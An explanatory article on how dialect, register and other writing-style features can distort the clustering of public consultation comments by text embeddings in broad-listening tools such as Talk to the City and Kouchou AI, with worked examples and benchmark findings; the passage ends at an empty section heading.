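# How writing style can distort the clustering of participants' opinions by text embeddings

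## How a text pipeline turns comments into an opinion map

An opinion map places comments, or the people who wrote them, close together when software rates their views as similar. Public bodies use these maps to get an overview of consultations that bring in thousands of free-text answers, a practice its advocates call broad listening. Tools for making these maps include Talk to the City, developed by the American non-profit AI Objectives Institute, and Kouchou AI, a Japanese tool that builds on it. Some versions of these tools convert each comment into a long list of numbers and group comments whose lists are close together. The numbers depend on both what a comment claims and how its author writes, so writing style can distort the map.

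Suppose a city proposes to raise the single bus fare and to spend the money on evening services. Three residents send in comments:

- Ann, who writes standard English, is against: "The fare should not go up, because many people on low wages have no other way to get to work."
- Billy, who writes as people speak in Glasgow, is against too: "They shouldnae be puttin it up. Hunners ae folk oan low pay cannae get tae their work any other way."
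- Clare, who writes standard English, is in favour: "The fare should go up, because many people on low wages need the evening buses that it would pay for."

An opinion map should place Ann and Billy together, because they oppose the rise for the same reason. But Ann's comment is worded much more like Clare's. Counting each word once, it shares eleven words with Clare's and six with Billy's.

A comment's stance is the position it takes on a question, here for or against the rise. Its style is the way its author writes, including dialect, register, fluency, spelling and length. A dialect is a variety of a language shared by a regional or social group, with its own regular grammar and vocabulary. In Billy's dialect, the ending "-nae" negates an auxiliary verb, so "shouldnae" and "cannae" aren't mistakes. Register is the level of formality a writer adopts for an occasion. Ann would probably put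 her point differently in a text message to a friend. A style confound is a difference in style that influences the grouping and that a reader could mistake for a difference of opinion.

### From a comment to a dot on the map

*2025年度 AIラボ年次報告書* (江盛, 大島 and colleagues), the fiscal-2025 annual report of Hiroshima Prefecture's AI laboratory, describes a trial of Kouchou AI in enough detail to follow a comment through the whole pipeline. The prefecture asked residents what digital technology should do for Hiroshima's future and collected 2,953 answers, up to 3,000 characters long, by web form, X, email, post and telephone. Collection produces a file of texts, typically a spreadsheet with one comment per row.

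The next step, claim extraction, is optional. A large language model (a program trained on a large amount of text to read and write ordinary prose) restates each comment as one or more short claims that make sense alone. It separates points that the writer ran together and supplies subjects that the writer omitted. In Hiroshima, the 2,953 answers became 3,179 claims. The laboratory also ran the tool on 4,924 posts from X about the election for governor, which yielded only 3,570 claims because many of the posts were news links or advertisements with no opinion to extract. Whether the model restates people faithfully is a separate problem. The later steps that produce the map use only the restated claims, not the original wording.

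An embedding model then takes in each claim, or each raw comment if there was no extraction, and returns a sentence embedding: a vector of a few hundred to a few thousand numbers. The Hiroshima team used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, which returns 3,072. The individual numbers have no meaning that a person could read off. What the pipeline uses is how the vectors lie relative to one another, and the common measure of that is cosine similarity:

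cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

To compute the cosine similarity of two vectors, one multiplies their corresponding numbers, adds up the products and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

A toy model with only three numbers shows what is at stake for Ann, Billy and Clare. Let the first number stand for topic, the second for stance and the third for style, and let this model respond more strongly to style than to stance:

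- Ann = (2, −1, 2)
- Billy = (2, −1, −2)
- Clare = (2, 1, 2)

Each vector has length 3, so the cosine similarity is (4 + 1 − 4)/9, or 0.11, for Ann and Billy and (4 − 1 + 4)/9, or 0.78, for Ann and Clare. The model places Ann closer to Clare, who disagrees with her, than to Billy, who agrees. If the weights are swapped so that stance counts 2 and style counts 1, Ann and Billy score 0.78 and Ann and Clare score 0.11. The comments are the same in both cases, and only the share of the vector given to each property changes. Real embeddings have no separate slot for stance or style, so the balance between them is much harder to see.

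江盛 and colleagues say this step is meant to bring together opinions that are close in meaning even when their wording differs. Designers want an embedding to do this, but whether a given model does it for Billy has to be tested. The Hiroshima trial doesn't settle the question, because the team checked extraction, time saved and the effect of different prompts, but did not compare writers by style.

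People can't read a chart with 3,072 axes, so the next step is dimension reduction, which shortens each vector, usually to two numbers. These set a dot's horizontal and vertical position on the map. Kouchou AI uses UMAP, a method designed to keep each point near its neighbours. It runs UMAP before grouping the comments, so any errors UMAP introduces into the positions also affect the groups.

Clustering takes those positions and returns a group number for each dot. The textbook method is k-means. The user picks a number of groups, k, and the algorithm searches for k centres that minimise the sum of squared distances from each point to its nearest centre. It starts with provisional centres, assigns every point to the closest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. The result can be good but not the best possible. Suppose we ask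 for two groups from the toy vectors in which style outweighs stance. The squared distance is 4 between Ann and Clare and 16 between Ann and Billy. K-means minimises only distance and has no term for agreement, so the best solution pairs Ann with Clare and leaves Billy by himself.

According to Hiroshima's laboratory, Kouchou AI instead merges similar opinions in stages to build a two-level hierarchy, with a small number of broad groups that contain finer ones. The user sets the number of groups at each level in advance, though the tool's developers have discussed relaxing this. Notes from a development meeting, *Regular Wide-ranging AI Development*, include a suggestion to use the cube root of the number of extracted opinions, which gives about 22 groups for 10,000 opinions.

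A language model then names the groups. It receives a sample of representative opinions from each fine group and writes a label and a short description. It uses those labels to write labels for the broad groups, then uses the broad groups to write an overall summary. The wording of the prompt strongly affects the labels. With Kouchou AI's standard prompt, 16 of the 20 broad labels in the Hiroshima survey contained the word "digital", which does little to distinguish groups in a survey about digital technology. With a prompt that staff had written to bring out areas of daily life, 6 of 20 contained it. The groups also differed between the two runs, so the new labelling prompt may not explain the whole change.

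Labelling can also hide the influence of style. The labelling model names what the sampled opinions in a group have in common. If people were grouped mainly because they write alike, the model will probably still find a topic that most of them mention, and the label will look like any other. In the Hiroshima results, more than one fine group was named "digital support for older people". A style confound could produce such duplicates by splitting people who make the same point, but so could ordinary noise in the clustering. The laboratory reports the duplicates without investigating their cause.

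The last step turns the positions, groups and labels into a web page that shows each opinion as a coloured dot, with the labels on top. For example, Iwate Prefecture's report on its own trial of Kouchou AI, *県民の多様な声の可視化をAIで支援する『ブロードリスニング』の検証結果について*, includes a map of 177 comments by primary-school pupils about their lessons. A reader can open any dot to see the opinion behind it.

### Which tools group by embedding

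The name Talk to the City covers several programs, and only some of them work as just described. *Talk to the City*, an early product page from the AI Objectives Institute, describes a pipeline in which a language model extracts key arguments and the software then arranges similar ones into clusters and subclusters, which users explore on a map. By July 2024 there were two versions, Turbo and Scatter, according to *TTTC commentary manuscript* (nishio, 2024). (nishio is Nishio Hirokazu, a Japanese developer who has run and adapted the software.) Scatter is the version that embeds text and plots it. Takahiro Anno, a software engineer who practised broad listening in his 2024 campaign for governor of Tokyo, has described using an OpenAI embedding model and vectors of about 1,500 numbers.

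Turbo's output was a report. Talk to the City's undated *tttc-turbo documentation* describes it as turning interviews, surveys and forum posts into "atomic" claims under topics and subtopics. The newer line of the software seems to have gone further in this direction. AI Objectives Institute's *Process Card* (May 2024) links to a code repository named tttc-light-js and lists prompts that tell a language model how to extract, cluster, merge and summarise people's views. It describes no embedding step. The institute also planned to compare the tool's results with those of topic modelling and clustering, which it called simpler methods. That comparison would be odd if the tool itself clustered vectors, so the topic tree in this version appears to come from a language model that reads the claims. The institute called the software alpha-stage and fast-changing at the time, and details may well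 have changed since, but Carnegie Endowment (2026) still describes Talk to the City as a platform that produces structured reports.

Anno's team released Kouchou AI in March 2025. In *public information AI*, nishio describes it as reusing parts of Talk to the City and adding a way to drill down from broad groups to finer ones, along with a function that picks out dense clusters of opinion.

| Tool | Date of the description | Extracts claims | Embeds text | Forms groups by | Shows |
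|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talk to the City, Scatter | in use July 2024 | yes | yes | closeness of vectors | map |
| Talk to the City, process card version 0.2 | May 2024 | yes | none described | a language model's reading, two levels | report |
| Kouchou AI | released March 2025, Hiroshima trial in fiscal 2025 | yes | yes | UMAP, then hierarchical clustering, two levels | map, labels and summary |

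Because of this distinction, the problem with embeddings is limited to pipelines that group vectors, such as Scatter and Kouchou AI. A tool that has a language model sort the claims may also treat Billy unfairly, but it would do so by misreading his claim or filing it under the wrong topic, and detecting that would require different tests. The same applies to the system that Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026) present in *Traceable by Design*, which they built for a European Commission consultation. A language model assigned topics to 4,322 submissions and backed every assignment with a verbatim quotation.

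Governments already use these tools in official work. According to nishio's *シン東京2050ブロードリスニング*, the Tokyo Metropolitan Government announced on 31 January 2025 that it had updated its long-term strategy after analysing 27,915 opinions with Talk to the City and other methods. In Hiroshima, a staff member told the laboratory that sorting about 3,000 free-text answers used to take several days by hand and now took less than half an hour. Because the tools save so much time, officials will often see the map before they see the comments.

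### Comments, people and small groups

Each dot on these maps usually represents one claim, and one person can make several. In *TTTC*, nishio describes a map of public comments on AI and copyright collected by Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs. It shows 5,957 opinions extracted from the comments of 2,013 people, or about three dots per person. One person's dots may land in different groups, and they should if that person made points about different things. Someone who makes six points has six times as many dots as someone who makes one, so the size of a group measures how many claims it holds and gives little indication of how many people made them.

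Clustering participants rather than comments requires a single vector for each person. A simple way to get one is to average the vectors of all their comments. This could make a style confound worse, because a person's topics change from comment to comment and partly cancel out in the average, while their dialect is present in every comment and remains. Polis, an older consultation tool, avoids this problem by grouping participants by how they vote on one another's statements, without using the text.

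Suppose the bus-fare consultation draws 180 comments, 100 against the rise and 80 in favour, and 30 of the opponents write like Billy. If the pipeline separates those 30 from the other opponents, the map shows groups of 80, 70 and 30. The largest group is now the one in favour, although most people who wrote in were against. A careful official could add the two groups of opponents back together if the labels made it clear that both oppose the rise. Labels such as "Hardship for low-paid workers" and "Anger about the bus company" wouldn't make that clear.

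Someone in a very small group loses more than that. Readers can take in only so many labels, and Kouchou AI's developers mention around 20 in one layer for 10,000 opinions, an average of 500 opinions per label. At that level, a point that a dozen people make will rarely get its own label. It will be grouped under a larger cluster's label or, with clustering methods such as HDBSCAN that may leave points unassigned, get no label at all. The function that picks out dense clusters is more selective still. Development notes from November 2024, *pTTTC2024 11 12* (2024), describe its benefit as reading 79 concentrated clusters instead of all 7,000 cases, and being able to cite 5 to 30 like-minded opinions instead of one. Even at 30 opinions each, 79 clusters would hold only 2,370, so about two-thirds of the 7,000 would fall outside what the official reads. For most of them that may do no harm, because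 somebody inside a cluster has made the same point. But if Billy's wording kept him out, the map doesn't show that he shares a view that may be common, and any detail that only he supplied, such as the early shift or the route with no train, goes unread.

Anno, who has sat in Japan's upper house since 2025, accepts that the tools can be systematically biased. He told Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Rewiring Democracy Now*, that he uses them to bring a wide range of views to his attention, not to count votes. This is a sensible answer to the problem of group sizes, but it does less for people whom the grouping hides, because their views are missing from that range. 江盛 and colleagues advise officials to check the original comments where necessary rather than take the output on trust, and they give examples of groups that looked odd enough to prompt a check. Billy's comment, however, would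 not look odd under a plausible but wrong label.

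## What sentence embeddings record about the way a comment is written

Whether Billy's vector is close to Ann's depends largely on the examples used to train the embedding model. Developers collect pairs of texts whose vectors should be close together, and an algorithm adjusts the model until they are. Developers don't give the model a definition of meaning, so anything the paired texts have in common, including their style, can help bring their vectors together.

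### Training on pairs

The usual method, contrastive training, starts from an existing language model and runs as follows:

1. Developers collect pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer. One text in each pair is the anchor and the other is the positive.
2. The model turns a batch of these pairs into vectors.
3. For each anchor, the training program computes the cosine similarity to its positive and to the texts from the other pairs in the batch. Those other texts serve as negatives, on the assumption that they have little to do with the anchor.
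4. A formula called the loss combines the similarities into one number, which is low when the positive scores well above the negatives.
5. The program changes the model's internal weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and moves on to the next batch.

Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, uses a standard version of the loss:

L = −log [ exp(s(a, p)/τ) / Σ exp(s(a, d)/τ) ]

In this formula, a is the anchor, p is its positive and s is cosine similarity. The sum runs over every candidate d (the positive and all the negatives), so the fraction is the positive's share of the total. The temperature τ, which Adeola set to 0.05, magnifies small differences in similarity, so a positive whose similarity to the anchor is 0.1 higher than a negative's contributes about seven times as much to the sum.

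To see how this affects style, suppose that, based on content alone, an anchor has a similarity of 0.60 to its positive and of 0.60 and 0.50 to two negatives. Suppose also that the model is sensitive to style, which adds 0.10 to the similarity of any text in the anchor's style.

| Texts in the anchor's style | Positive | Negative 1 | Negative 2 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| style ignored | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
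| all three | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| the positive only | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| negative 1 only | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 2.14 |

If everyone in the batch writes alike, style makes no difference, because the extra 0.10 multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, which cancels. If only the positive shares the anchor's style, the loss drops by about four-fifths, so training will strengthen the style signal. Style raises the loss only in the last row, where the positive makes the anchor's point in another style and a negative makes a different point in the anchor's style.

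Treating an embedding as a content part plus a style part is a simplification. Cosine similarity depends only on direction, so a larger style part leaves less room for content. This puts weak pressure on training to shrink style signals that never help with the training task, but not to remove those that do.

Real training data probably looks more like the second and third rows than the last. According to *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026), a benchmark for models that represent style, developers train general-purpose embedding models mainly on search data and on sentence pairs with labels for whether one follows from the other. A question and its answer from the same web forum tend to share a register and often some slang, while the rest of the batch may come from anywhere. This is also one reason why embeddings can group texts by the collection they came from, which a later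 section covers. Ann's and Billy's comments would make a useful training pair because they put the same point in standard English and in Glasgow dialect, but somebody would have to write such pairs on purpose.

Researchers who want vectors of style rather than meaning use essentially the same kind of loss but change which pairs count as positives. Their work shows how much the choice of pairs matters, since the formula itself doesn't favour meaning over style. *STEB* describes several such models. LUAR pairs texts by the same author, and CISR also requires the two texts to be on different topics, so that the model can't match them by topic. *Challenging Assumptions in Learning Generic Text Style Embeddings* (2025) applies the same idea to sentences, using those of the same style as positives and those of other styles as negatives.

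### Dialect spellings and tokens

Before an embedding model processes a comment, a program called a tokeniser splits the text into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary of common words and word fragments. Developers build this vocabulary from a large body of text, so a frequent standard word usually has its own entry, while the tokeniser splits a rarer spelling into fragments. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) gives the example of "building", which can be a single token, and "buildin", which can become three.

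Yang counted tokens per word with seven tokenisers, including those of GPT-2 and GPT-5, on tweets in African American English and on rewrites of them in standard English. The originals needed 0.07 more tokens per word on average, or about seven more in a comment of a hundred words. When a rule-based system converted standard American English text into other dialects, the Appalachian and Chicano English versions also needed more tokens than the original text, but the Indian and Singaporean English versions needed fewer. The dialects ranked in nearly the same order for every tokeniser.

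A model can still learn the meaning of a word split into fragments if the word appeared often enough in its training text. "Shouldnae" may have a less reliable vector than "shouldn't" because it is far rarer in most collections, but the extra fragments alone aren't evidence of this.

The splitting explains only part of the difference. Yang gave nine language models reasoning problems in standard and African American English, then trained a simple classifier to identify the dialect from each model's hidden state, the vector inside the network at the point where it produces an answer. The classifier was right at least 99% of the time. Yang then fed the same models the text one character at a time, which bypasses the usual splitting, and the classifier was still right 86% of the time for the worst model and over 94% for the other eight. These results make it plausible that sentence embeddings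 also record dialect, since developers often build embedding models from language models that generate text. But the later training on pairs changes the vectors, and Yang did not run this classifier on embeddings.

### Dialect pairs in an embedding model

Yang ran a different test on an embedding model, Google's EmbeddingGemma, and the result looks much more reassuring. The model has 300 million parameters and returns up to 768 numbers for each text. Yang used two collections of texts that differ in dialect but are supposed to match in meaning. MultiVALUE contains the rule-generated versions in five dialects. ParallelAAVE contains tweets that people wrote in African American English, each paired with a standard version written by a human.

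To provide reference points for the scores, Yang also altered the standard texts. In one version, Yang replaced 5% of the characters at random, which Yang calls swapping. Other versions had random characters inserted, 15% of characters dropped, or capitals scattered through the words. Yang also used Google Translate to translate the texts into six languages, including French and Yoruba.

All five rule-generated dialects had an average cosine similarity above 0.98 to the standard text, higher than every damaged or translated version (0.659 to 0.978). Tweets in African American English averaged 0.92. That was higher than standard tweets with dropped characters (0.840) and the best translation (0.872), but lower than standard tweets with inserted characters (0.951) or with one character in twenty replaced by a random one (0.956). Unrelated documents averaged 0.41.

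Yang reads these scores as evidence that the model detects the same meaning despite a change in form. Both dialect scores are far above the baseline for unrelated documents and above the scores for most other changes to a text's form. Yang also checked whether the model gives high similarity scores to text that is easy to predict. If it did, versions that were harder for language models to predict should have scored lower, but they tended to score higher, with correlations of 0.54 on MultiVALUE and 0.43 on the tweets.

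This is enough for Yang's purpose. The paper goes on to show that language models solve problems less accurately in African American English, and the similarity test makes it unlikely that the problems had changed their meaning. Clustering also requires a comparison with texts that disagree, which Yang did not measure. People who answer a consultation are all writing about the same proposal, so the floor of 0.41 isn't relevant to them. Billy needs to be closer to Ann than Clare is. If Ann and Billy score 0.92 but Ann and Clare score 0.95, the embedding places Ann closer to the wrong person.

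An average also leaves out the direction of the change. Suppose each dialect comment's embedding is the same small distance from that of its standard version. The average is the same whether these shifts point in unrelated directions or all in one direction. Unrelated shifts are noise and may cancel out across a large group of comments, but shifts in one direction move all the dialect comments together.

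The 0.92 is probably the more relevant of the two dialect scores for a consultation. A rule-based system changes only the features its rules cover, while people who write in a dialect also choose different words and spellings. But the human rewriters may have slightly changed the content of some tweets, so dialect may not account for the whole gap.

Yang's later results give a reason not to read too much into a high similarity. In the language models' final hidden states, African American English stayed closer to standard English than the translations and damaged versions did. Yet it reduced the models' accuracy more, by about 3 percentage points, compared with 1.2 or less for the others.

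### A near-copy against a faithful rewrite

Adeola built a benchmark, FOF-Bench, to test embeddings on texts that share most of their wording but differ in a fact, which is closer to the case of Ann and Clare. Each item has an original text, a near-copy with one fact or logical relation altered, and a rewrite meant to keep every fact in another style. One original is about a woman who loves the game Bubble Witch. The near-copy changes the game to Candy Crush, while the rewrite keeps Bubble Witch but describes her as "absolutely fond of playing the popular mobile game".

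Before any fine-tuning on such material, the small embedding model F2LLM-v2-80M placed the near-copy closer to the original than the faithful rewrite in 99.58% of 8,327 test items. Average similarity to the original was 0.992 for the near-copies and 0.827 for the rewrites. Part of that gap comes from length, discussed below, since the rewrites in the full collection average 574 words and the originals 116. A language model wrote both versions, and Adeola did not have people check how often it changed a fact by mistake, but bad items alone are unlikely to explain such a lopsided result.

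A second collection, DiSC, consists of texts that other researchers had rewritten along several dimensions of style. Given one text, the same untuned model ranked a version with the same content in another style above a text with different content 99.87% of the time.

These results are compatible because the two benchmarks compared the faithful rewrite with different alternatives. In FOF-Bench, the alternative was nearly identical to the original. In DiSC, it was about something else and, by Adeola's description, wasn't in the original's style either, so a shared style could not have brought it closer to the original. A harder DiSC test suggests that the faithful rewrite would have been closer even if the alternative had shared the original's style. Adeola pooled texts with many different contents and styles, looked up each text's nearest neighbours, and found that 98.84% of those neighbours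 came from the same source text as the text itself.

The scores suggest that, in this model, a difference of subject moves a text's embedding a long way, a change of style moves it a moderate distance, and the replacement of a single fact barely moves it. Opposing comments about bus fares can differ by only one "not". But opponents in a real consultation don't submit near-copies of each other's comments, and they usually give different reasons, so the FOF-Bench figure exaggerates the danger that style will distort the clusters. The DiSC figure doesn't rule out that danger, because people who answer the same question rarely differ as much as two texts on unrelated subjects. Style would probably matter less in a broad survey, where comments range from clinics to buses, than in a consultation on one yes-or-no proposal.

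### Recovering style from the vector

Researchers can also test what an embedding contains by probing it, which means training a small classifier to predict a property of the text from the embedding alone. If the classifier does better than guessing, the embedding contains information about that property.

Rivera Soto and colleagues tested how well a classifier could use a model's embeddings to predict 46 features of reviews, blog posts, Reddit comments and Stack Exchange posts, such as the number of punctuation marks, syllables and pronouns. For each feature, they sorted the texts into five balanced bands, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The classifier was right 43% to 52% of the time with general-purpose embedding models, and 52% to 61% with language models such as BERT and RoBERTa, which were trained to fill in missing words but not on pairs of texts. The comparison isn't controlled,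 because the two sets of models differ in other ways, but it fits the idea that training for meaning removes some of the information about surface features and leaves much of it in place.

However, nearly all of these features are counts, which tend to rise with the length of the text, so a vector that recorded little besides length would probably do quite well on the probes. The probes show that embeddings retain facts about form, but they are weaker evidence that embeddings retain dialect or register.

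The other results in *STEB* suggest the opposite, and Rivera Soto and colleagues conclude that general-purpose embedding models consistently fail at tasks about style. One task is to match texts by style when one of the candidates shares the topic but not the style. Eight of the nine general-purpose models got about 5% of these items right, while StyleDistance, which its developers trained to separate style from content, got 44%. The benchmark also uses k-means to cluster texts labelled by attributes such as author, register or dialect, and scores how well the clusters match the labels, from 0 for no relation to 100 for a perfect match. General-purpose models scored between 3 and 11, and STAR, the best of the style models, scored 26.

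Much of this repeats what DiSC showed, that when content differs a lot, it determines which texts are close. One of the authorship tests is more informative because topic gives no clue to who wrote the texts. The general-purpose models scored 43 to 48 on that test, where guessing gives 50, so their cosine similarities gave no useful sign that one person had written both texts. This is evidence against the worry that any quirk of style will pull comments together. For example, the map is unlikely to show that Ann likes semicolons and Clare doesn't.

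Dialect may differ from other features of style, since it changes many words at once, and in similar ways for everyone who uses it. On *STEB*'s three dialect collections, the general-purpose models scored between 22 and 27 and StyleDistance scored 57, so dialect isn't the main thing the general-purpose models record either. But the content of these collections also varies. None of the tasks matches the conditions of an opinion map, where the topic is fixed, the disagreement is narrow and a minority of the comments share a dialect.

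The probe results and the clustering scores can both be correct. A classifier needs only one direction in which the texts differ consistently, even if that direction accounts for a tiny part of the distance between them. K-means adds up squared differences over every direction, so a property that a classifier recovers easily may hardly affect the groups. *Embedding Style Beyond Topics* (2025) examines distance more directly. It measures how widely embeddings scatter and correlates changes in that scatter with changes in readability and in the rates of function words (such as "of" and "would"), punctuation and parts of speech. This can link a feature to the layout of the vectors, whereas a probe shows only that the feature can be recovered.

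### Misspelling, capitals and second-language writing

The effect of a style change also depends heavily on the model. Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Claims Evolve*, using a fact-checking task in which a system has to find existing fact-checks that apply to a claim from social media. They had GPT-4o rewrite claims with misspellings and in four varieties of English, including two that are creoles or close to them, then measured how much worse eleven embedding models performed. For comparison, they included BM25, an older method that matches words and uses no embeddings.

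The table shows how scores changed on the claims that the systems had to match to short fact-check statements. Scores are out of 100 and are highest when the right fact-checks come first.

| Search method | Heavy misspelling | African American English | Jamaican Patois | Nigerian Pidgin | Singlish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | −15.0 | −9.2 | −6.7 | −5.0 | −1.6 |
| all-MiniLM-L12-v2 | −13.6 | −6.7 | −10.0 | −5.8 | +0.2 |
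| all-distilroberta-v1 | −13.9 | −4.4 | −11.4 | −6.6 | −0.7 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | −8.4 | −3.8 | −7.5 | −8.5 | −1.3 |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | −0.5 | −1.9 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 0.0 | −1.0 | −0.2 | −0.9 | −1.2 |

The three small embedding models lost more performance on Jamaican Patois than plain word-matching did, even though designers use embeddings to handle differences in wording. The performance of the two large models, both built from a language model with seven billion parameters, hardly changed. Magomere and colleagues suggest that this is because larger models have more capacity and recent training data contains more social media, but they did not test either explanation.

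When the systems had to match claims to full fact-checking articles, the larger model, NV-Embed-v2, still lost 3 to 5 points in each of the four varieties, and all-MiniLM-L12-v2 lost 7 to 15. The rewrites may be milder than what people send in, because GPT-4o also checked them, and a human review found that it rejected over 40% of the valid ones.

Capital letters gave the most extreme result. Putting a whole claim in capitals lowered the score of all-distilroberta-v1 by 35 points but did not lower the scores of all-MiniLM-L12-v2 and all-mpnet-base-v2, whose tokenisers, unlike the first model's, treat capitals and lower-case letters as the same. A resident who writes in capitals could therefore end up in a different part of the map under all-distilroberta-v1. Whoever runs the pipeline can prevent this by converting all comments to lower case, which is much easier than standardising a dialect.

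These losses show that some vectors moved far enough to worsen the results of a search through thousands of fact-checks. They don't show whether the vectors moved in the same direction, which would form a group. None of these studies tested text-embedding-3-large, the OpenAI model that the Hiroshima team used, so we can only guess that it behaves like the large models in the table.

The effect of second-language writing is harder to judge than that of misspelling. Learners misspell words, but they also leave out articles, choose unexpected prepositions and carry over sentence patterns from their first language, and a test with typing errors doesn't cover these other features. Yang's test includes Indian and Singaporean English, but these are established varieties with many fluent speakers, so they can't substitute for learner English. *STEB* includes a collection labelled by the writer's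 first language, but its summary scores combine that collection with others, so they don't measure how far the embedding of a learner's comment is from that of a fluent comment making the same point.

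## When a difference in style is large enough to form a cluster

K-means compares ways of dividing the whole collection of comments. Whether a difference in style forms a cluster therefore depends on how far the style moves comments compared with everything else that varies among them, and on how many people write that way. The same difference can form a cluster in one consultation and have no effect in another, so no fixed distance between Billy's comment and Ann's is enough to put them in separate groups.

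### How much variance a split removes

The sum of squared distances that k-means minimises is

J = Σ ‖x − m(x)‖²

The sum runs over all comments, where x is a comment's vector and m(x) is the mean of the vectors in its group. J divided by the number of comments is the within-group variance, which is the average squared distance from a comment's vector to its group's mean. With only one group, this is the variance of the whole collection. The best split into two groups is the one that reduces the within-group variance the most.

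Suppose a split puts a share p of the comments in the smaller group and 1 − p in the larger, and that the two group means are a distance d apart. The overall mean lies on the line between them, (1 − p)d from the smaller group's mean and pd from the larger group's. For any group, the average squared distance to an outside point equals the average squared distance to the group's own mean plus the squared distance from that mean to the point. So when each group gets its own centre in place of the overall mean, the variance falls by

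p · (1 − p)²d² + (1 − p) · p²d² = p(1 − p)d²

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an even split, 0.16 when the smaller group has 20% of the comments and 0.0475 when it has 5%. Splitting comments by a dialect that 5% of people use would remove as much variance as splitting them by an evenly divided opinion only if the dialect moved comments more than twice as far as the opinion did. A very small group can still get its own centre if it is far enough away, because the formula squares the distance. *Natural Language Processing* (2026), a practical course, lists this sensitivity to outliers among the method's weaknesses.

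The formula also applies to Ward's method, a common way of merging groups in stages. At each stage, the method picks the merge that adds the least to the sum that k-means minimizes.

### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from a consultation. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2(1 − cosine similarity). The average cosine similarity of 0.92 that Yang found between tweets in African American English and their rewrites in standard English therefore corresponds to an average squared distance of 0.16.

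Suppose 20% of participants write in a dialect that moves each of their comments by this distance in the same direction. A split between dialect and standard English then removes 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.0256.

Suppose also that half of the participants support the proposal and half oppose it, with the same share of dialect writers on each side. If reversing a comment's stance always moves its embedding along the same line, and the reversed comment has a cosine similarity of 0.95 to the original, the squared distance between them is 0.10. A split by stance removes 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.025. The split by dialect removes slightly more, so k-means with two groups separates people by how they write, and each group contains as many supporters as opponents.

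Suppose that only half of the squared shift is common to all dialect comments and the rest varies from comment to comment. The squared distance between the dialect mean and the standard mean then drops to 0.08, and k-means splits the comments by stance.

| Split | Smaller group | Squared distance between means | Variance removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| By dialect, shift fully shared | 20% | 0.16 | 0.0256 |
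| By stance | 50% | 0.10 | 0.0250 |
| By dialect, half of squared shift shared | 20% | 0.08 | 0.0128 |

The first result is fragile, since the stance split would remove more if 19% of participants wrote in dialect instead of 20%. But the assumed similarity of 0.95 between supporters and opponents matters more than the exact share. If they were as similar as Adeola's near-copies and originals, at 0.992, the stance split would remove only 0.004, and the dialect split would remove more even if only about a sixth of the dialect's squared shift were shared. However, the 0.992 comes from a different model, and real supporters and opponents usually differ in their reasons as well as their stance. If most opponents mention low pay and most supporters mention evening buses, the two means are further apart and the stance split removes more.

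### The shared style shift

The worked example used the same average similarity, 0.92, in both dialect cases and got opposite results. To see why, write the vector of each dialect comment as

dialect version = standard version + s + e

Here s, the shared style shift, is the average change over all the dialect comments, and e is the rest of the change in each comment, which averages to zero. The average squared change is ‖s‖² plus the average of ‖e‖². Yang's 0.92 puts this total at 0.16 but can't be used to work out how much comes from each part.

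Only the consistent shift, s, moves the mean of the dialect comments away from the mean of the standard ones. The individual changes scatter the dialect comments around their own mean, and separating dialect from standard English can't remove that scatter. So a model with a high average similarity can produce a dialect cluster if its shift is consistent, while a model with a lower average similarity may not if its shifts are inconsistent.

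Anyone with matched pairs can measure s by subtracting each standard vector from its dialect counterpart and averaging the differences. I would guess that a fair part of Billy's shift is shared across his comments, because endings such as "-nae" recur in many of them.

Different languages are an extreme case of a shared shift. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Sachan and colleagues, 2025) uses a multilingual model to embed, among other texts, German and French summaries of Swiss Federal Supreme Court decisions. The direction in which the embeddings varied most separated the two languages almost exactly, although the summaries covered the same decisions. This shows that a shared shift can dominate an embedding, but we can't infer the size of Billy's shift from it, because a dialect is much closer to the standard variety than French is to German.

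Fan and colleagues also offer a reason why such shifts survive training. Developers often fill a training batch with texts from a single source. Since a style shared by the whole batch cancels out of the loss, training on these batches doesn't bring texts from different sources closer together. The same would apply to a dialect if its texts mostly came from a few sources, such as particular forums.

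### More groups and broader questions

Raising k can change whether the clusters follow opinion, as well as how detailed they are. The table continues the worked example, assuming that comments differ only in stance and dialect.

| Number of groups | Shift fully shared | Half of squared shift shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | standard; dialect | for; against |
| 3 | standard for; standard against; all dialect | standard for; standard against; all dialect |
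| 4 | every combination separate | every combination separate |

With three groups, k-means has to put two of the four combinations in the same group. Combining dialect supporters with dialect opponents adds back only 0.005 of variance, because both groups are small, while combining dialect supporters with the other supporters adds back 0.0064 even when only half of the squared shift is shared. The map therefore shows people who write standard English as two camps and everyone who writes in the dialect as one group, regardless of stance. At these proportions, this happens once about 40% of the squared shift is shared. An official who found that the two-group map followed stance would have no warning of this.

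In the bus-fare consultation with 180 comments, all 30 people who write like Billy oppose the rise. With a fully shared shift and the same assumed distances, clustering the comments into two groups separates them by stance. Clustering them into three produces groups of 80, 70 and 30 comments, the misleading map described earlier.

Real comments also differ in their reasons and subjects, and a clustering tool with a limited number of groups may separate comments by those differences instead of by style. Suppose a broad survey draws equal numbers of comments about clinics and buses, and the squared distance between the two topic means is 0.8. A split by topic removes 0.20, about eight times as much as the dialect split. The top-level groups will therefore follow topic, and style will seem harmless. But within the bus comments, dialect and stance compare just as they did in the narrow consultation,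 so style can form subclusters inside each topic if the user asks for more groups or the tool subdivides broad ones.

The low style-clustering scores that Rivera Soto and colleagues found for general-purpose models may partly reflect how they chose the number of clusters, k. They set k to the number of style labels in each collection. If content varies more than style, those few clusters will mostly follow content, and the score will be low even if a larger k would have split each topic by style.

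### Groups that follow authors and sources

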